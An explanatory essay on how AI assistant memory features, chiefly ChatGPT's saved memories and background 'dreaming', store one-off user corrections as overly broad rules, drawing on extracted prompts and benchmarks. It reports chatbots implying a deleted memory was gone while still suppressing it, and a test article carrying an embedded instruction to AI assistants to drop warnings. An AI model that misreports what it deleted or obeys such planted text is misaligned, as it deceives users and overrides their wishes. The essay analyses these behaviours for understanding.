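# How One-Off User Corrections Become Permanent Memories in AI Assistants

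## How a correction turns into a standing rule

Some AI assistants, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Claude Code, keep notes about their users. The assistant saves a line of text based on one conversation and receives it again in a later one. Many of these notes begin as feedback. When a user objects to something in a reply, the assistant changes it and may also write down a rule so that the user doesn't have to object again. This works well unless the user meant the objection to apply only to that reply.

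A *one-off correction* is feedback that a user gives about one reply, file or task without intending it to apply to later ones. A *lasting preference* is something the user wants respected in later tasks too, either everywhere or within stated limits. The *scope* of a stored rule is the set of situations the user means it to cover. *Overgeneralisation* is storing or applying feedback more broadly than the user meant.

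### What the model has in front of it

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, do not change while people use it, and each reply depends on those parameters and the text sent with the request. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless". Even within a single chat, the model can use earlier messages only because the software sends them again with each new one. All the text sent with a request is the model's *context*. The context window is the limit on the combined length of the context and the model's output, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

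Part of the context is the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company places ahead of the conversation to direct its model. It can include instructions on what to store about users. Many companies do not publish their system prompts, but users sometimes obtain one, often by prompting the model to repeat it, and post the result, known as an *extracted prompt*. For several assistants, an extracted prompt is the only public record of the storage instructions. It is weaker evidence than a company's own documentation because the copy may have gaps or mistakes and the company can change the original without announcing it.

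Memory features add one more piece of text. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, credits memory with turning "a stateless text generator" into an adaptive agent, but the mechanism is plain enough. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, put it in two steps. A writing process *W* turns the history of past conversations *H* into a store of notes, *M* = *W*(*H*). When a new request *q* comes in, a retrieval process picks out the relevant notes, *r* = *R*(*M*, *q*), and the model answers from *q* and *r*. The history *H* plays no direct part in the answer. If *W* drops the circumstances in which the user said something, the model that reads the note later has no way of getting them back. (Some systems store and retrieve whole past conversations, which avoids this particular loss but takes up far more of the context.)

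The model reads a stored note and usually tries to follow it, much as it would follow an instruction the user had just typed, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes stored instructions as context, not enforced configuration.

### Two corrections and the four steps

In one invented case, a user asks a chat assistant for help with a condolence note and replies to the draft, "too cheerful, drop the exclamation marks". The assistant fixes the draft and stores "User dislikes exclamation marks". In another, a programmer working on an urgent fix tells a coding assistant, "skip the tests, just patch it". The assistant patches the code and stores "User prefers not to write tests".

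A *memory write* stores text that the assistant will see in later conversations. An *explicit request*, such as "remember this", shows that the user wants something kept, though not always how widely it should apply. The notes about exclamation marks and tests are both *automatic writes*, because neither user asked for them. A month later, the first note makes a birthday invitation oddly flat, and the second leaves a new payment feature without tests. Neither user has much reason to connect the result with a passing remark.

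To turn a correction into a standing rule, a system must detect the feedback, decide whether to store it, word the note, and retrieve the note later. The correction's scope can be lost at any of these four steps. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, uses a similar but coarser division into summarisation, storage and retrieval.

Corrections are hard to notice because users often address them to the assistant doing the task and not to its memory. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, classes such remarks as implicit feedback and warns that they are easily lost when the session ends. A correction can also be saved without its context. A user may say "drop the exclamation marks" several messages after mentioning a condolence note, and a detector that passes on only that sentence loses the connection to the note. For this reason,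 once a message looks like a correction, the coding system described in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks the recent conversation.

When deciding what to store, a system can make the cruder mistake of saving a correction that was meant only for the current task. MindMemOS sorts corrections into task-temporary, scenario-specific and long-term, and makes no new note of the task-temporary ones. Sometimes the user's wording shows whether a correction should last, as when Zhou and colleagues contrast "be detailed this time" with "from now on, be more detailed". Neither of the invented corrections contains a cue like that, so the system has to judge from the situation.

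The type of task gives some indication of whether a request is temporary. When Tan and colleagues gathered real preferences from chat logs, they excluded conversations that consisted mostly of rewriting, polishing or translating, because people in them typically express temporary requirements. This filter would have excluded the condolence note. They then had a model compare each remaining preference with its source conversation and check for faults, including "one_off_requirement", which means that a constraint on a single task has been recorded as a standing preference. In their example, a user asks once for a snippet in ANSI C, a standardised form of the C language, and this is recorded as a general preference for ANSI C. People seem able to make such judgements when they can see the conversation. Two annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of a sample of these checks, and the model's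 judgements matched theirs on 86.0% and 90.5%, though the checks also covered whether the recorded preference was accurate at all.

Systems in use can be much less selective about what they save. The blog essay *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* relays the experience of a user of Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, who had 10,134 notes after 32 days. A manual clean-up left 224, and only 38 of those needed no rewording. This is only one person's store, and many of the discarded notes were presumably duplicates or trivia rather than overgeneralised corrections.

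Conditions drop out when a system words the note it will store. Garg and colleagues test for this loss with facts about invented people. One short essay mentions that a man called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The system must then say whether he would draw one now, after meditating. If it has shortened its note to "Sylas draws elaborate maps", it will get this wrong, however good the model reading the note is.

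The note about tests has also lost its condition, and the rewording has turned an order about a patch, "Skip the tests," into a description of the programmer, "Prefers not to write tests." The programmer may like writing tests and simply have been short of time. The action may also have changed, since the programmer might have meant only that the assistant should not run the existing tests. The shift from order to preference matters because, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent reasons over a fact but applies a preference as a standing instruction.

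Widening a correction is sometimes reasonable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who complains, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The corresponding Mem0 note records a general preference for cleaning up before finishing coding tasks. This extends the correction well beyond one session, which is justified because "again" indicates a repeated problem.

The last step is retrieving the note. A system may load its notes at the start of every conversation, or search for those that resemble the new request. Resemblance doesn't reliably show whether a rule applies. Even if the assistant had stored the better rule "keep condolence notes sombre", a search could return it for a birthday card, since both are short personal messages, and the model could act on it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalisation, found that memory systems returned notes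 even when they were entirely irrelevant, and that models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The retrieval finding is stronger evidence, because attention is an internal weighting of the input and only a loose guide to what affects an answer.

### One sentence, many possible rules

Suppose the assistant tries to do this properly and store "skip the tests, just patch it" with the right scope. At least four rules fit what the programmer said:

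- Skip the tests for this patch. The rule expires within the hour and there is nothing to store.
- Skip the tests for urgent fixes. It would come into force again at the next outage.
- Skip the tests in this project, perhaps because it is a prototype that nobody will maintain.
- Skip the tests in all code. This is the rule that the stored note expresses.

Other rules are possible, and their scopes can overlap. "Urgent fixes in any project" and "all work in this project" share some cases, but neither contains the other. All the possible rules give the same instruction for the current patch and differ only in cases that have not come up yet, so one correction does not determine how broadly it should apply.

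Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, worked through the same problem in a much simpler setting. Their agent performs an abstract action on coloured shapes while a teacher corrects it. If the agent acts on a red square and the teacher says "no, do it quickly", the rule could be about red squares, red things, or squares, and a single correction cannot show which. For each candidate rule, the agent tracks evidence in favour (α) and evidence against (β), and takes α/(α + β) as its degree of belief. If it is certain of the colour and shape, the correction adds one to α for all three rules, so rules that started with the same α and β remain equally believed.

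Later evidence separates these rules. If the agent then acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", that counts against the rule about red things, but not against the rules about squares and red squares. The agent could also ask which rule the teacher had in mind. Appelgren and Lascarides mention this option but do not use it in their experiments.

The programmer's next ordinary feature could serve the same purpose as the red circle. If the assistant writes tests for it and the programmer keeps them, that is evidence against the rule about all code. But an assistant that has already stored the rule and follows it will leave the tests out, so it gets no evidence against the rule unless the programmer notices and complains.

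### Too wide, out of date, or out of place

A programmer who finds the tests missing again cannot tell from this alone what went wrong. The note may have been too broad when the assistant wrote it, as "User prefers not to write tests" was. This fault turns a one-off correction into a permanent rule. It can also develop over several remarks. *Always-On Agents* describes a preference for fast checkout that grows over many individually harmless turns, until the agent takes it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

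A note can also start out right and go out of date. Perhaps the programmer did want no tests in a prototype, but the prototype has since become a product. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this sort. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later having broken a leg. The user never mentions giving up the bicycle, but the assistant should stop planning commutes around it. The best system in their main comparison handled 55.2% of the test questions correctly. The cycling note was correct when the assistant wrote it, so more care over its scope then would not have helped.

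Finally, even a sound and current note should sometimes be set aside. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the circumstances. In one example, the user will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand, and wants advice on what to get from a counter at a market. When the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn, the sensible answer is the urn. Claude Opus 5 picked that answer from a list of four, but when writing its own reply, it advised skipping the urn and having coffee later at another shop. Across eight models, the written replies applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of the scored pairs. No note could list every occasion for ignoring it, so much depends on the judgement of the model that reads it.

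An outdated note needs revising when circumstances change, and one applied in the wrong context needs better retrieval or better judgement at the time of the reply. Neither remedy helps much if the note was too broad from the start. When a search returns "User prefers not to write tests" for a programming task, it has worked correctly, and the model has no evidence that the programmer meant something narrower.

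### The cost of forgetting

An assistant could avoid overgeneralising from corrections by storing none of them, but its users would then have to repeat themselves. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to write an instruction down when they type the same correction they typed in the last session. MindMemOS describes both the risk of discarding useful corrections and the risk of turning temporary ones into unconditional memories.

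The blog essay on memory benchmarks argues that saving a wrong note is worse than missing a useful one, because the user can typically fix a gap by explaining once more, while a wrong note can come back for weeks. That seems right for a stray fact. It is less convincing for corrections about how to work, where a forgetful assistant can repeat the mistake in every session. Zhou and colleagues built 19 test tasks from one programmer's past corrections, keeping only sources of friction that had recurred. Coding agents with no stored preferences failed 68.4% of the checks on whether they had followed the programmer's preferences, and agents with Mem0 failed 57.5%. The figures describe a single person's preferences, but this person was plainly explaining things more than once.

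Language models can also mistake neglect of a user's preference for overuse. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether a reply had made proper use of what a user said earlier. When the reply had neglected a preference that applied, the judges labelled it as overusing one in 26.6% of cases. On a subset that people also judged, the people recognised 94.4% of the neglected preferences and the best model recognised 63.9%. A developer who relied on such a judge could end up making a forgetful assistant store even less. Lu and colleagues guard against rewarding forgetfulness by scoring a model on how often it uses a preference where it should, minus how often it uses one where it should not. A model that never applies any preference therefore gets zero, the same as one that always does.

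## ChatGPT's saved memories and the "remember this" command

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of its users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), people could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or let it "pick up details itself". In the company's first example, a user has explained that meeting notes should have headlines, bullets and a summary of action items at the bottom, and ChatGPT writes later recaps that way. This example is easy because the user named the task along with the preference.

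The programmer Simon Willison worked out the next day how the model writes its notes. He asked ChatGPT to show everything from the words "You are ChatGPT" onwards, and reported the result in a post also called *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024). The extracted prompt describes a tool named "bio", a function that the model can call by addressing a message to it instead of to the user. ChatGPT's software stores whatever plain text the model sends to bio and includes it in later conversations, in a part of the context called the "model set context". The 2024 instruction was three sentences long and left the model to determine what to save. Users could read the stored notes as a list in ChatGPT's settings and delete them one at a time. OpenAI calls these notes *saved memories*.

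The instruction does not mention any search for relevant notes, and its wording suggests that ChatGPT showed the model the whole list every time. If so, only a note's own wording could keep the model from applying it to an unrelated task.

### The rules for writing a note

By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the instruction had grown to several hundred words, according to extracted copies. siddh (2025) posted one dated 8 August in *GPT-5*, while Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* is dated 7 August and credits a post on X. Their rules for the bio tool are almost the same, but Dejan's copy has two extra lines, one against storing filler text such as "lorem ipsum" and one against storing machine-generated IDs. OpenAI may have been running slightly different versions, or somebody may have added the lines after the text was extracted. Because the copies agree on everything else, they are unlikely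 to be wholly invented. Even an accurate copy only shows what OpenAI asked of the model, and the model may not always have complied.

When a message contains a phrase like "remember that", "store this" or "note that", the model has to work out whether the user is asking it to save something. If so, it must call the tool, even if the information is already on the list or "appears extremely trivial or fleeting". A later line repeats that an explicit request overrides all the exclusions, presumably because a user who says "remember this" and later finds that ChatGPT didn't has a fair complaint.

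People also say "remember" when they mean "bear in mind while you finish this". If the model is unsure whether the user wants something saved, the prompt requires it to ask. A general instruction near the top of the same prompt makes this harder, because it bans phrases such as "do you want me to" and "should I" and allows at most one necessary clarifying question, at the start of a reply. The model can still ask, but not in the most natural words. More importantly for corrections, no rule requires the model to ask how widely the saved text should apply, only whether to save it.

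The model may save information without being asked if it will be useful in future conversations and "valid for a long time". Phrases such as "from now on" and "going forward" count as signs of this. The model has to consider saving anything that will probably be true for months or years, and such information is worth saving if it would probably change future replies "in similar situations". The model should not save short-lived, random or redundant facts, details that could feel creepy, or anything from text that the user wants translated or rewritten. It should save sensitive information, such as diagnoses or religion, only if the user clearly asks.

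Much of this is sensible for corrections, including the attention to "from now on". The rule about rewriting helps less than it might seem to, because it covers only the text the user is working on, not the user's remarks about it. It would keep a letter's contents off the list, but a complaint about the letter's tone could still be saved.

The larger gap is that the rules test how long something will stay true but barely address where it applies. Someone might want sombre condolence notes all their life but write only three, so the preference is lasting but its scope is tiny. The phrase "in similar situations" comes closest to addressing scope, but it only helps the model decide whether to save a memory. The rules don't require the model to name those situations in the saved memory.

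A test of duration may even favour the wrong wording. If a user asks for the exclamation marks to be taken out of a letter, "User wants the exclamation marks taken out of today's letter" fails because it is short-lived, while "User dislikes exclamation marks" passes because it sounds lasting.

### "Got it" and "User prefers"

Two other details of the August 2025 prompt could make a one-off correction more likely to become permanent. This is an interpretation of the extracted text, and nobody appears to have measured the details' effect.

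Under one rule, the model should call the bio tool before it writes anything like "noted", "got it" or "I'll remember that". Presumably OpenAI wanted to stop the model from promising to remember things it hadn't saved. The rule makes sense for "I'll remember that", but "got it" is also an ordinary reply to a correction, meaning only "understood". A model that followed the rule literally would save something to memory whenever it acknowledged a correction this way.

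The model could also read the rule less literally, as covering only replies to users who ask for something to be saved, since it appears in the list of instructions about those requests. Or it could avoid the problem by skipping the pleasantry and presenting the new draft. The prompt doesn't show how GPT-5 usually resolved this, so answering that would require testing the model.

A message to the tool should also begin with "User", the user's name, or "Forget", except on "very rare occasions". The obvious verbs to follow "User" are "prefers", "likes" and "is". A correction is usually about a draft or a piece of code, so this format makes it more likely that the correction will be reworded as a statement about the user, as happened with "User prefers not to write tests".

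A note in this form can still record the circumstances. In the prompt's first example, the user prefers "concise, no-nonsense confirmations" when they ask for a double check of an earlier reply. This could well have begun as a complaint about one long-winded answer, but the note limits the preference to double checks. Another example lists basketball and weightlifting as the user's hobbies and adds that the user sometimes runs, "but not for fun". A model that imitated these examples closely would write fairly careful notes. However, the prompt has no rule requiring such qualifications, so the model has to notice them in the examples.

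### The condolence note, with and without "remember this"

The user's correction of the draft, "too cheerful, drop the exclamation marks", contains no request to save anything and no "from now on". The user will send the letter today and won't need it again. A model that applied the rules sensibly would fix the draft and rightly save nothing to memory.

A one-off remark about exclamation marks could still be saved as a lasting preference. The model might treat it as evidence of the user's taste, assume that tastes last for years, and save "User dislikes exclamation marks". Or it might begin its reply with "Got it, here is a quieter version". Read literally, the rule requires a memory write before such a reply, so the model would have to find something to save.

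Now suppose the user says, "Too cheerful, drop the exclamation marks. Remember this." The model must save a memory, even if the information is fleeting, and it doesn't have to ask anything because the user clearly wants something saved. But the request doesn't specify what "this" covers. It could mean the punctuation or the tone, and it could apply to condolence notes, all letters, or everything the user writes. "User dislikes exclamation marks" and "User prefers a sombre tone without exclamation marks when writing condolence notes" both satisfy every rule in the extracted prompt, and the second follows the pattern of the prompt's own example.

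The user could have supplied the scope by saying "remember this for condolence notes", but some users don't know that ChatGPT will carry the note into other conversations. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) draws on interviews with 18 users of ChatGPT and other assistants. A substantial group of them believed that memory lasted only for a single conversation. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". Someone who believes this has no reason to add "just for this letter" to a correction. The sample was small, and most of the participants were in their early twenties, so it can't show how common the belief is.

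The model could also keep the condition without being told to, or ask a question that the rules don't require. If it does neither, the remaining safeguard is for users to check the saved memory themselves. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has displayed a "Memory updated" notice that leads to the list of notes. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) tested this and found that the notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved a memory. Even when it does appear, the fault is hard to spot at that moment, because "User dislikes exclamation marks" looks about right to someone who has just asked for exclamation marks to be removed.

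### What ChatGPT has actually saved

Nobody has published how often ChatGPT stores a one-off correction as a general rule, but researchers have examined real users' saved memories, which show at least who starts the saving process. OpenAI's help page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Most of the entries researchers have examined don't fit this definition.

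*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from chat histories donated by 80 people. A search of the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that" found an explicit request for only 84 entries (4%). Zaman and Hoque ran a similar search, allowing for some typing errors, on 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found explicit requests for 4.64%.

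The overwhelming majority of writes were automatic, though the share is probably a little smaller than these numbers suggest. Neither "from now on, keep my emails short" nor "in future, use metric units" contains any of the trigger words that Dash and colleagues list, so a search for those words would count the resulting notes as automatic. This error would have to be very large to change the picture. For one-off corrections, this means that the model's judgement about what is lasting governs most of the list, and the rule about compulsory writes governs only a small part.

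Dash and colleagues also checked whether the notes reflected what people had said. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with access to the user's full history, rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or a fair paraphrase. But this measures whether the conversation supports a note, so many highly rated notes could still apply a request more broadly than the user intended. For example, "User dislikes exclamation marks" shares its key words with "drop the exclamation marks" and would probably score well.

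In one of their examples, a person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another person asked for cheap meal suggestions for more energy during the day, and ChatGPT noted that they wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet. In both cases, ChatGPT turned a request for help with one thing into a statement about the person, which starting a note with "User" seems to encourage. Neither inference is unreasonable, since most people who want similar bands do like Nirvana.

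There is also one clear case of a one-off edit being saved to memory. A user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, "Not travel writer and photographer", and unrelated to virtual reality. ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The person was presumably a fictional character, and the note may have been useful if the user was writing a long story. ChatGPT stored the outcome of the correction rather than a rule such as "User dislikes travel writers", so the example shows that one-off edits can trigger a memory write, but not that ChatGPT overgeneralises from them.

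Zaman and Hoque, studying health privacy, found temporary complaints saved as standing descriptions. In one entry the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever" and more. (They replaced identifying details in their examples with invented ones.) A cough isn't a correction, but the present tense creates the same problem as "prefers" in the note about exclamation marks, since nothing in the entry would show a model reading it six months later that the cough had gone. The August 2025 rules exclude both short-lived facts and unrequested health information. The entries come from each user's whole history up to February 2026, so this one may date from before those rules, but OpenAI had already said at the 2024 launch that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unprompted.

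First-hand reports by users are few and harder to interpret than they look. The best dated one is in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (11 July 2025). The reporter had once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT had remembered a dislike of lentils ever since, treating a single request as a lasting preference. The reporter never claims to like lentils, so the preference may have been accurate. The article also does not specify whether the dislike was on the list of saved memories, and by then ChatGPT could also draw on past chats without a separate note.

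In the OpenAI forum thread *How to stop 4o from inserting into memory everytime it uses browse*, a GPT-4o user complained that ChatGPT saved each command of the form "use browse to..." to memory before carrying it out. Clearing the saved memories did not help. These were one-off instructions, but the behaviour sounds more like a malfunction than a misjudgement about the user's preferences.

The closest estimate of how often one-off requests become saved memories comes from a laboratory test that did not use ChatGPT's memory feature. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models hold a conversation and then write notes about the user, following a generic memory prompt. In one set of episodes, the user asked only for a two-line summary of a news article. In 45% of those episodes, GLM-5.3 Flash saved a note that the user preferred brevity in general.

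The same study tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When the article also contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted short answers without warnings, Luna stored a note about brevity in 13% of episodes but never included the part about warnings. Cahyono also had users remark, during chats about topics like a dinner menu or a parking form, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Luna's notes recorded this in 99% of episodes. That figure is less relevant than it looks because "hopeless with numbers" is already a general description, so Luna had little generalizing to do.

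None of these percentages carries over to ChatGPT, which has its own prompt and training. Measuring ChatGPT's rate would require a sample of corrections that users meant for one occasion, a count of those that led to notes, and a judgement of each note's scope. Donated chat histories could supply the first two, but researchers would have to ask the users what they meant.

### Deleting the note

A programmer or letter-writer who suspects a bad rule cannot remove it by deleting the conversation in which it began. OpenAI explained at the launch that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that deleting a chat does not erase them. Saved memories last until the user deletes them. If the user deletes the chat about the condolence letter, "User dislikes exclamation marks" stays on the list, but the only record of why the user said it is gone, which makes the note harder to judge,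 even for the user.

Deleting a saved memory does not delete the chat it came from, and since April 2025, first for paying users, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past chats as well as saved memories. To remove something completely, users have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, says the same applies to files and connected apps that contain the information. It also says OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

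Users can also tell ChatGPT to forget something. In the extracted prompts, the model does this by sending the bio tool a plain sentence, such as "Forget that the user is shopping for an oven." The sentence doesn't identify the saved memory by number or label, so some part of the system has to find the right one. The prompts do not explain how.

In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, published in July 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, reported that requests to delete a memory were unreliable. In the tests Bogen describes, chatbots sometimes deleted the memory. At other times they suggested it was gone, and said only when pressed that it was still there and they were suppressing it. Bogen refers to "several systems" without naming ChatGPT, and gives no counts. A reader commented that they had tried to reproduce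 the result with ChatGPT and failed.

A model's admission that it is suppressing a memory may be wrong too, because the model has no reliable access to how the company's software stores its notes. The information could also have come back from an old chat after the note itself was gone. Either way, the correction the user thought they had withdrawn still shapes the replies.

Preventing a saved memory is easier than removing one. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, which would suit a condolence letter, but they also don't appear in the user's history. In *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, a post on OpenAI's forum, zhuxioangkai asks for a switch that would let people keep a conversation about "one-off contexts" in their history without letting it affect later ones. Either option requires the user to realize, before making a correction, that ChatGPT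 might turn it into a rule.

Finding the responsible note has become somewhat easier. One of the 18 interviewees complained that they could see when a new memory was saved but never which memories had been used in a reply. ChatGPT can now list sources below a personalised reply, including saved memories, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The older list of separate notes has a practical advantage here, and some users objected in 2026 when OpenAI labelled it "legacy" and offered a continually updated summary instead. In a reply to Deltarune in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one of them explained that when a saved memory was wrong or stale, users could find that item and fix or delete it.

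## ChatGPT's memory summary written in the background

Until April 2025, ChatGPT carried only its saved memories from one conversation to the next. On 10 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT could now "reference all your past conversations", according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (2025). OpenAI kept the saved memories and added a process that reads a user's chat history in the background and selects what to remember. A more capable version followed on 4 June 2026. OpenAI's post announcing that version, *Dreaming*, calls the process "dreaming". A more descriptive term is *background synthesis*, because the process rereads past chats and rewrites a summary of the user.

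The bio tool writes each saved memory during a chat, using whatever is in the model's context. Background synthesis runs repeatedly over a growing history, and each run can change what earlier runs produced. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how often the process runs, how many chats it reads or what instructions it follows, so anyone asking how it affects a correction has only a fairly general description to work from.

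### No request and no notice

With saved memories, a remark like "too cheerful, drop the exclamation marks" affected later chats only if the model saved a note during that conversation. With background synthesis, the remark can affect them just by being in the chat history. OpenAI presents this as a benefit because memory can pick up what people mention naturally, "without relying on explicit requests to remember something". But the user gets the revised draft and sees no sign that the remark might affect later chats. Synthesis also runs outside the conversation, so the user can't be asked what they meant.

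In one respect this should make overgeneralisation less likely, because other conversations can rule out some of the rules that fit a single correction. If the same user has sent birthday invitations full of exclamation marks, a process that reads both chats could infer that the correction was about condolence notes. It could also go back to the original chat, where the purpose of the letter is obvious. A mistaken conclusion need not last, since OpenAI says on its help page that information derived from chat history, unlike an explicit saved memory, can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember.

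How well this works depends on what else is in the history. If someone has never used ChatGPT to write a cheerful letter, the history contains no counterexample to weigh against the correction.

Repetition can mislead too. According to a help article cited in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, recency and how often a user discusses a topic affect which memories stay "top of mind". OpenAI's help page did not mention this in late October 2026, and it may never have described the background process. If background synthesis uses these signals, a programmer who spends two weeks on outages and writes "skip the tests" every day will seem to have a strong general preference for skipping tests, even though every instance came from an urgent fix.

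The chat history also includes ChatGPT's own responses. Once ChatGPT starts leaving exclamation marks out of invitations, the history contains more invitations without them, and a process looking for patterns could count these as further evidence of the user's preference. OpenAI doesn't discuss this problem in its announcement.

If the process settles on a rule that is too broad, the user may not be able to find it. ChatGPT's settings include a *memory summary* page, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A punctuation habit seems likely to be left out. Someone puzzled by a flat birthday invitation could read the whole summary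 and find nothing about exclamation marks, even though the old remark still affects ChatGPT's replies.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI evaluated memory by whether ChatGPT carried useful context forward, followed preferences and constraints, and stayed current over time. It compared three generations of the memory available to paying users. The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported the scores, but neither gave a 2024 figure for staying current.

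| Goal | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: new version of dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The scores for carrying context forward measure factual recall. In OpenAI's example, a user who has discussed their camera before asks what to buy for automatic flash underwater. A good reply names a part that fits that camera, while a poor one gives a general checklist and leaves the user to check compatibility. For preferences, OpenAI's example is a vegetarian who asks for meal suggestions and should get vegetarian ones. The prompts for staying current have right answers that change over time.

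These are large improvements. OpenAI does not specify in its description of the tests which model produced each year's replies, so some of the gain may come from better language models rather than better memory.

None of the three scores, as OpenAI describes them, penalises ChatGPT for applying a preference too widely. In the vegetarian example, the preference should clearly apply, so a system that turned every passing remark into a universal rule could do very well on such a test. Lu and colleagues' scoring would expose this problem because it subtracts wrongly applied preferences. OpenAI may run similar checks internally, since it names relevance among the new system's aims, but nothing in its description suggests that the 71.3% includes one.

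One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows why such a check would be useful. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT has already learned from past travel planning that the user enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. Its reply says the user dislikes "cramped solo seating" and later ranks hawker centres, Singapore's open-air food halls, last of five suggestions because of the user's seating preferences. OpenAI presents this as a success, and it may be one. But if the user complained only once, about a cramped counter in another city, ChatGPT has moved some of Singapore's best-known food down the list because of that one complaint. OpenAI doesn't show the original remark, so readers can't tell whether the user was describing a lasting preference.

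### "Don't bring up Stan again"

OpenAI counts several kinds of statement as preferences. "I'm vegetarian" is a personal constraint, and "I live near San Francisco" implies that suggestions should be local. The company also includes instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, giving the example "don't bring up Stan again".

This could easily have started as a one-off correction, presumably made just after ChatGPT mentioned Stan. The word "again" extends the instruction beyond the current reply, perhaps to the rest of the conversation, to every conversation about the subject that led to Stan, or to everything from now on. "Bring up" also limits the instruction, since it usually means raising a subject unprompted. If Stan is a former partner, the user may never want to see the name in dating advice but still need help later with a letter to Stan about the lease.

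OpenAI treats the sentence as something to carry into later chats, which is probably right, because having to repeat it could be upsetting. Wording the memory is harder. "User doesn't want to talk about Stan" loses the exception in "Don't raise Stan unless the user does." Both versions would pass a test that only searched later dating advice for Stan's name. The test would also need a request like the one about the lease to tell them apart.

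### Out of date or too broad from the start

OpenAI's main example of an automatic memory update is a trip. Before the trip, ChatGPT stores "You're going to Singapore in July", and afterwards the background process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The first version was true when ChatGPT wrote it and went out of date at a predictable time, so the process needs little more than the current date to correct it.

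The memory "User dislikes exclamation marks" was too broad when it was written, so knowing the date doesn't help correct it. The 75.1% for staying current is therefore not evidence that the process can narrow such a rule.

Updating a memory can make its scope worse. In an FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, OpenAI said it introduced the new system because saved memories often became stale, users had to manage updates themselves, and memories could contradict one another, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". In that case the injury should take priority, at least until the ankle heals. But a user might ask for fewer exclamation marks in a condolence note in March and more of them in a party invitation in May. If the process treats this as a contradiction and keeps only the later request, the next condolence note will have too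 many exclamation marks. The requests conflict only when the memory omits their occasions, so the right fix is to restore the occasions and keep both requests.

### The controls in late 2026

A user who finds an overly broad rule in the summary can narrow it by typing the change into a box at the bottom of the page or by highlighting a passage and correcting it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Adding "only in condolence notes" would be enough. But the background process continues to update the summary, and OpenAI does not promise that the user's exact words will survive.

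The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but leaves the original source in place. It suits facts, such as the existence of Stan, better than rules of style, because ChatGPT can follow a rule without mentioning it. For example, it can leave exclamation marks out of an invitation without saying that the user dislikes them. Users can also tell ChatGPT not to *use* the information in future replies, which works better for rules.

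Where ChatGPT lists sources below a personalised reply, users may be able to mark one as relevant or not relevant. This is the most promising control against overgeneralisation, because the user judges a particular source against a particular reply. Marking the old chat about a condolence note as not relevant to a birthday invitation need not make it irrelevant to the next condolence note. However, the mark is itself feedback on one reply and also needs a scope, and OpenAI's help page does not explain whether it affects similar requests, all later requests or only that reply.

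*Project-only memory* lets ChatGPT users decide in advance which chats can share information. Users can group chats into projects, and with this setting on, chats in a project can draw on one another but not on outside chats or saved memories. Chats outside the project can't draw on anything in it either. In *ChatGPT release notes*, Willison welcomed the setting as the memory feature he had most wanted. He had earlier asked for control over which older conversations ChatGPT considers, on "as fine-grained a level as possible without it being frustrating to use".

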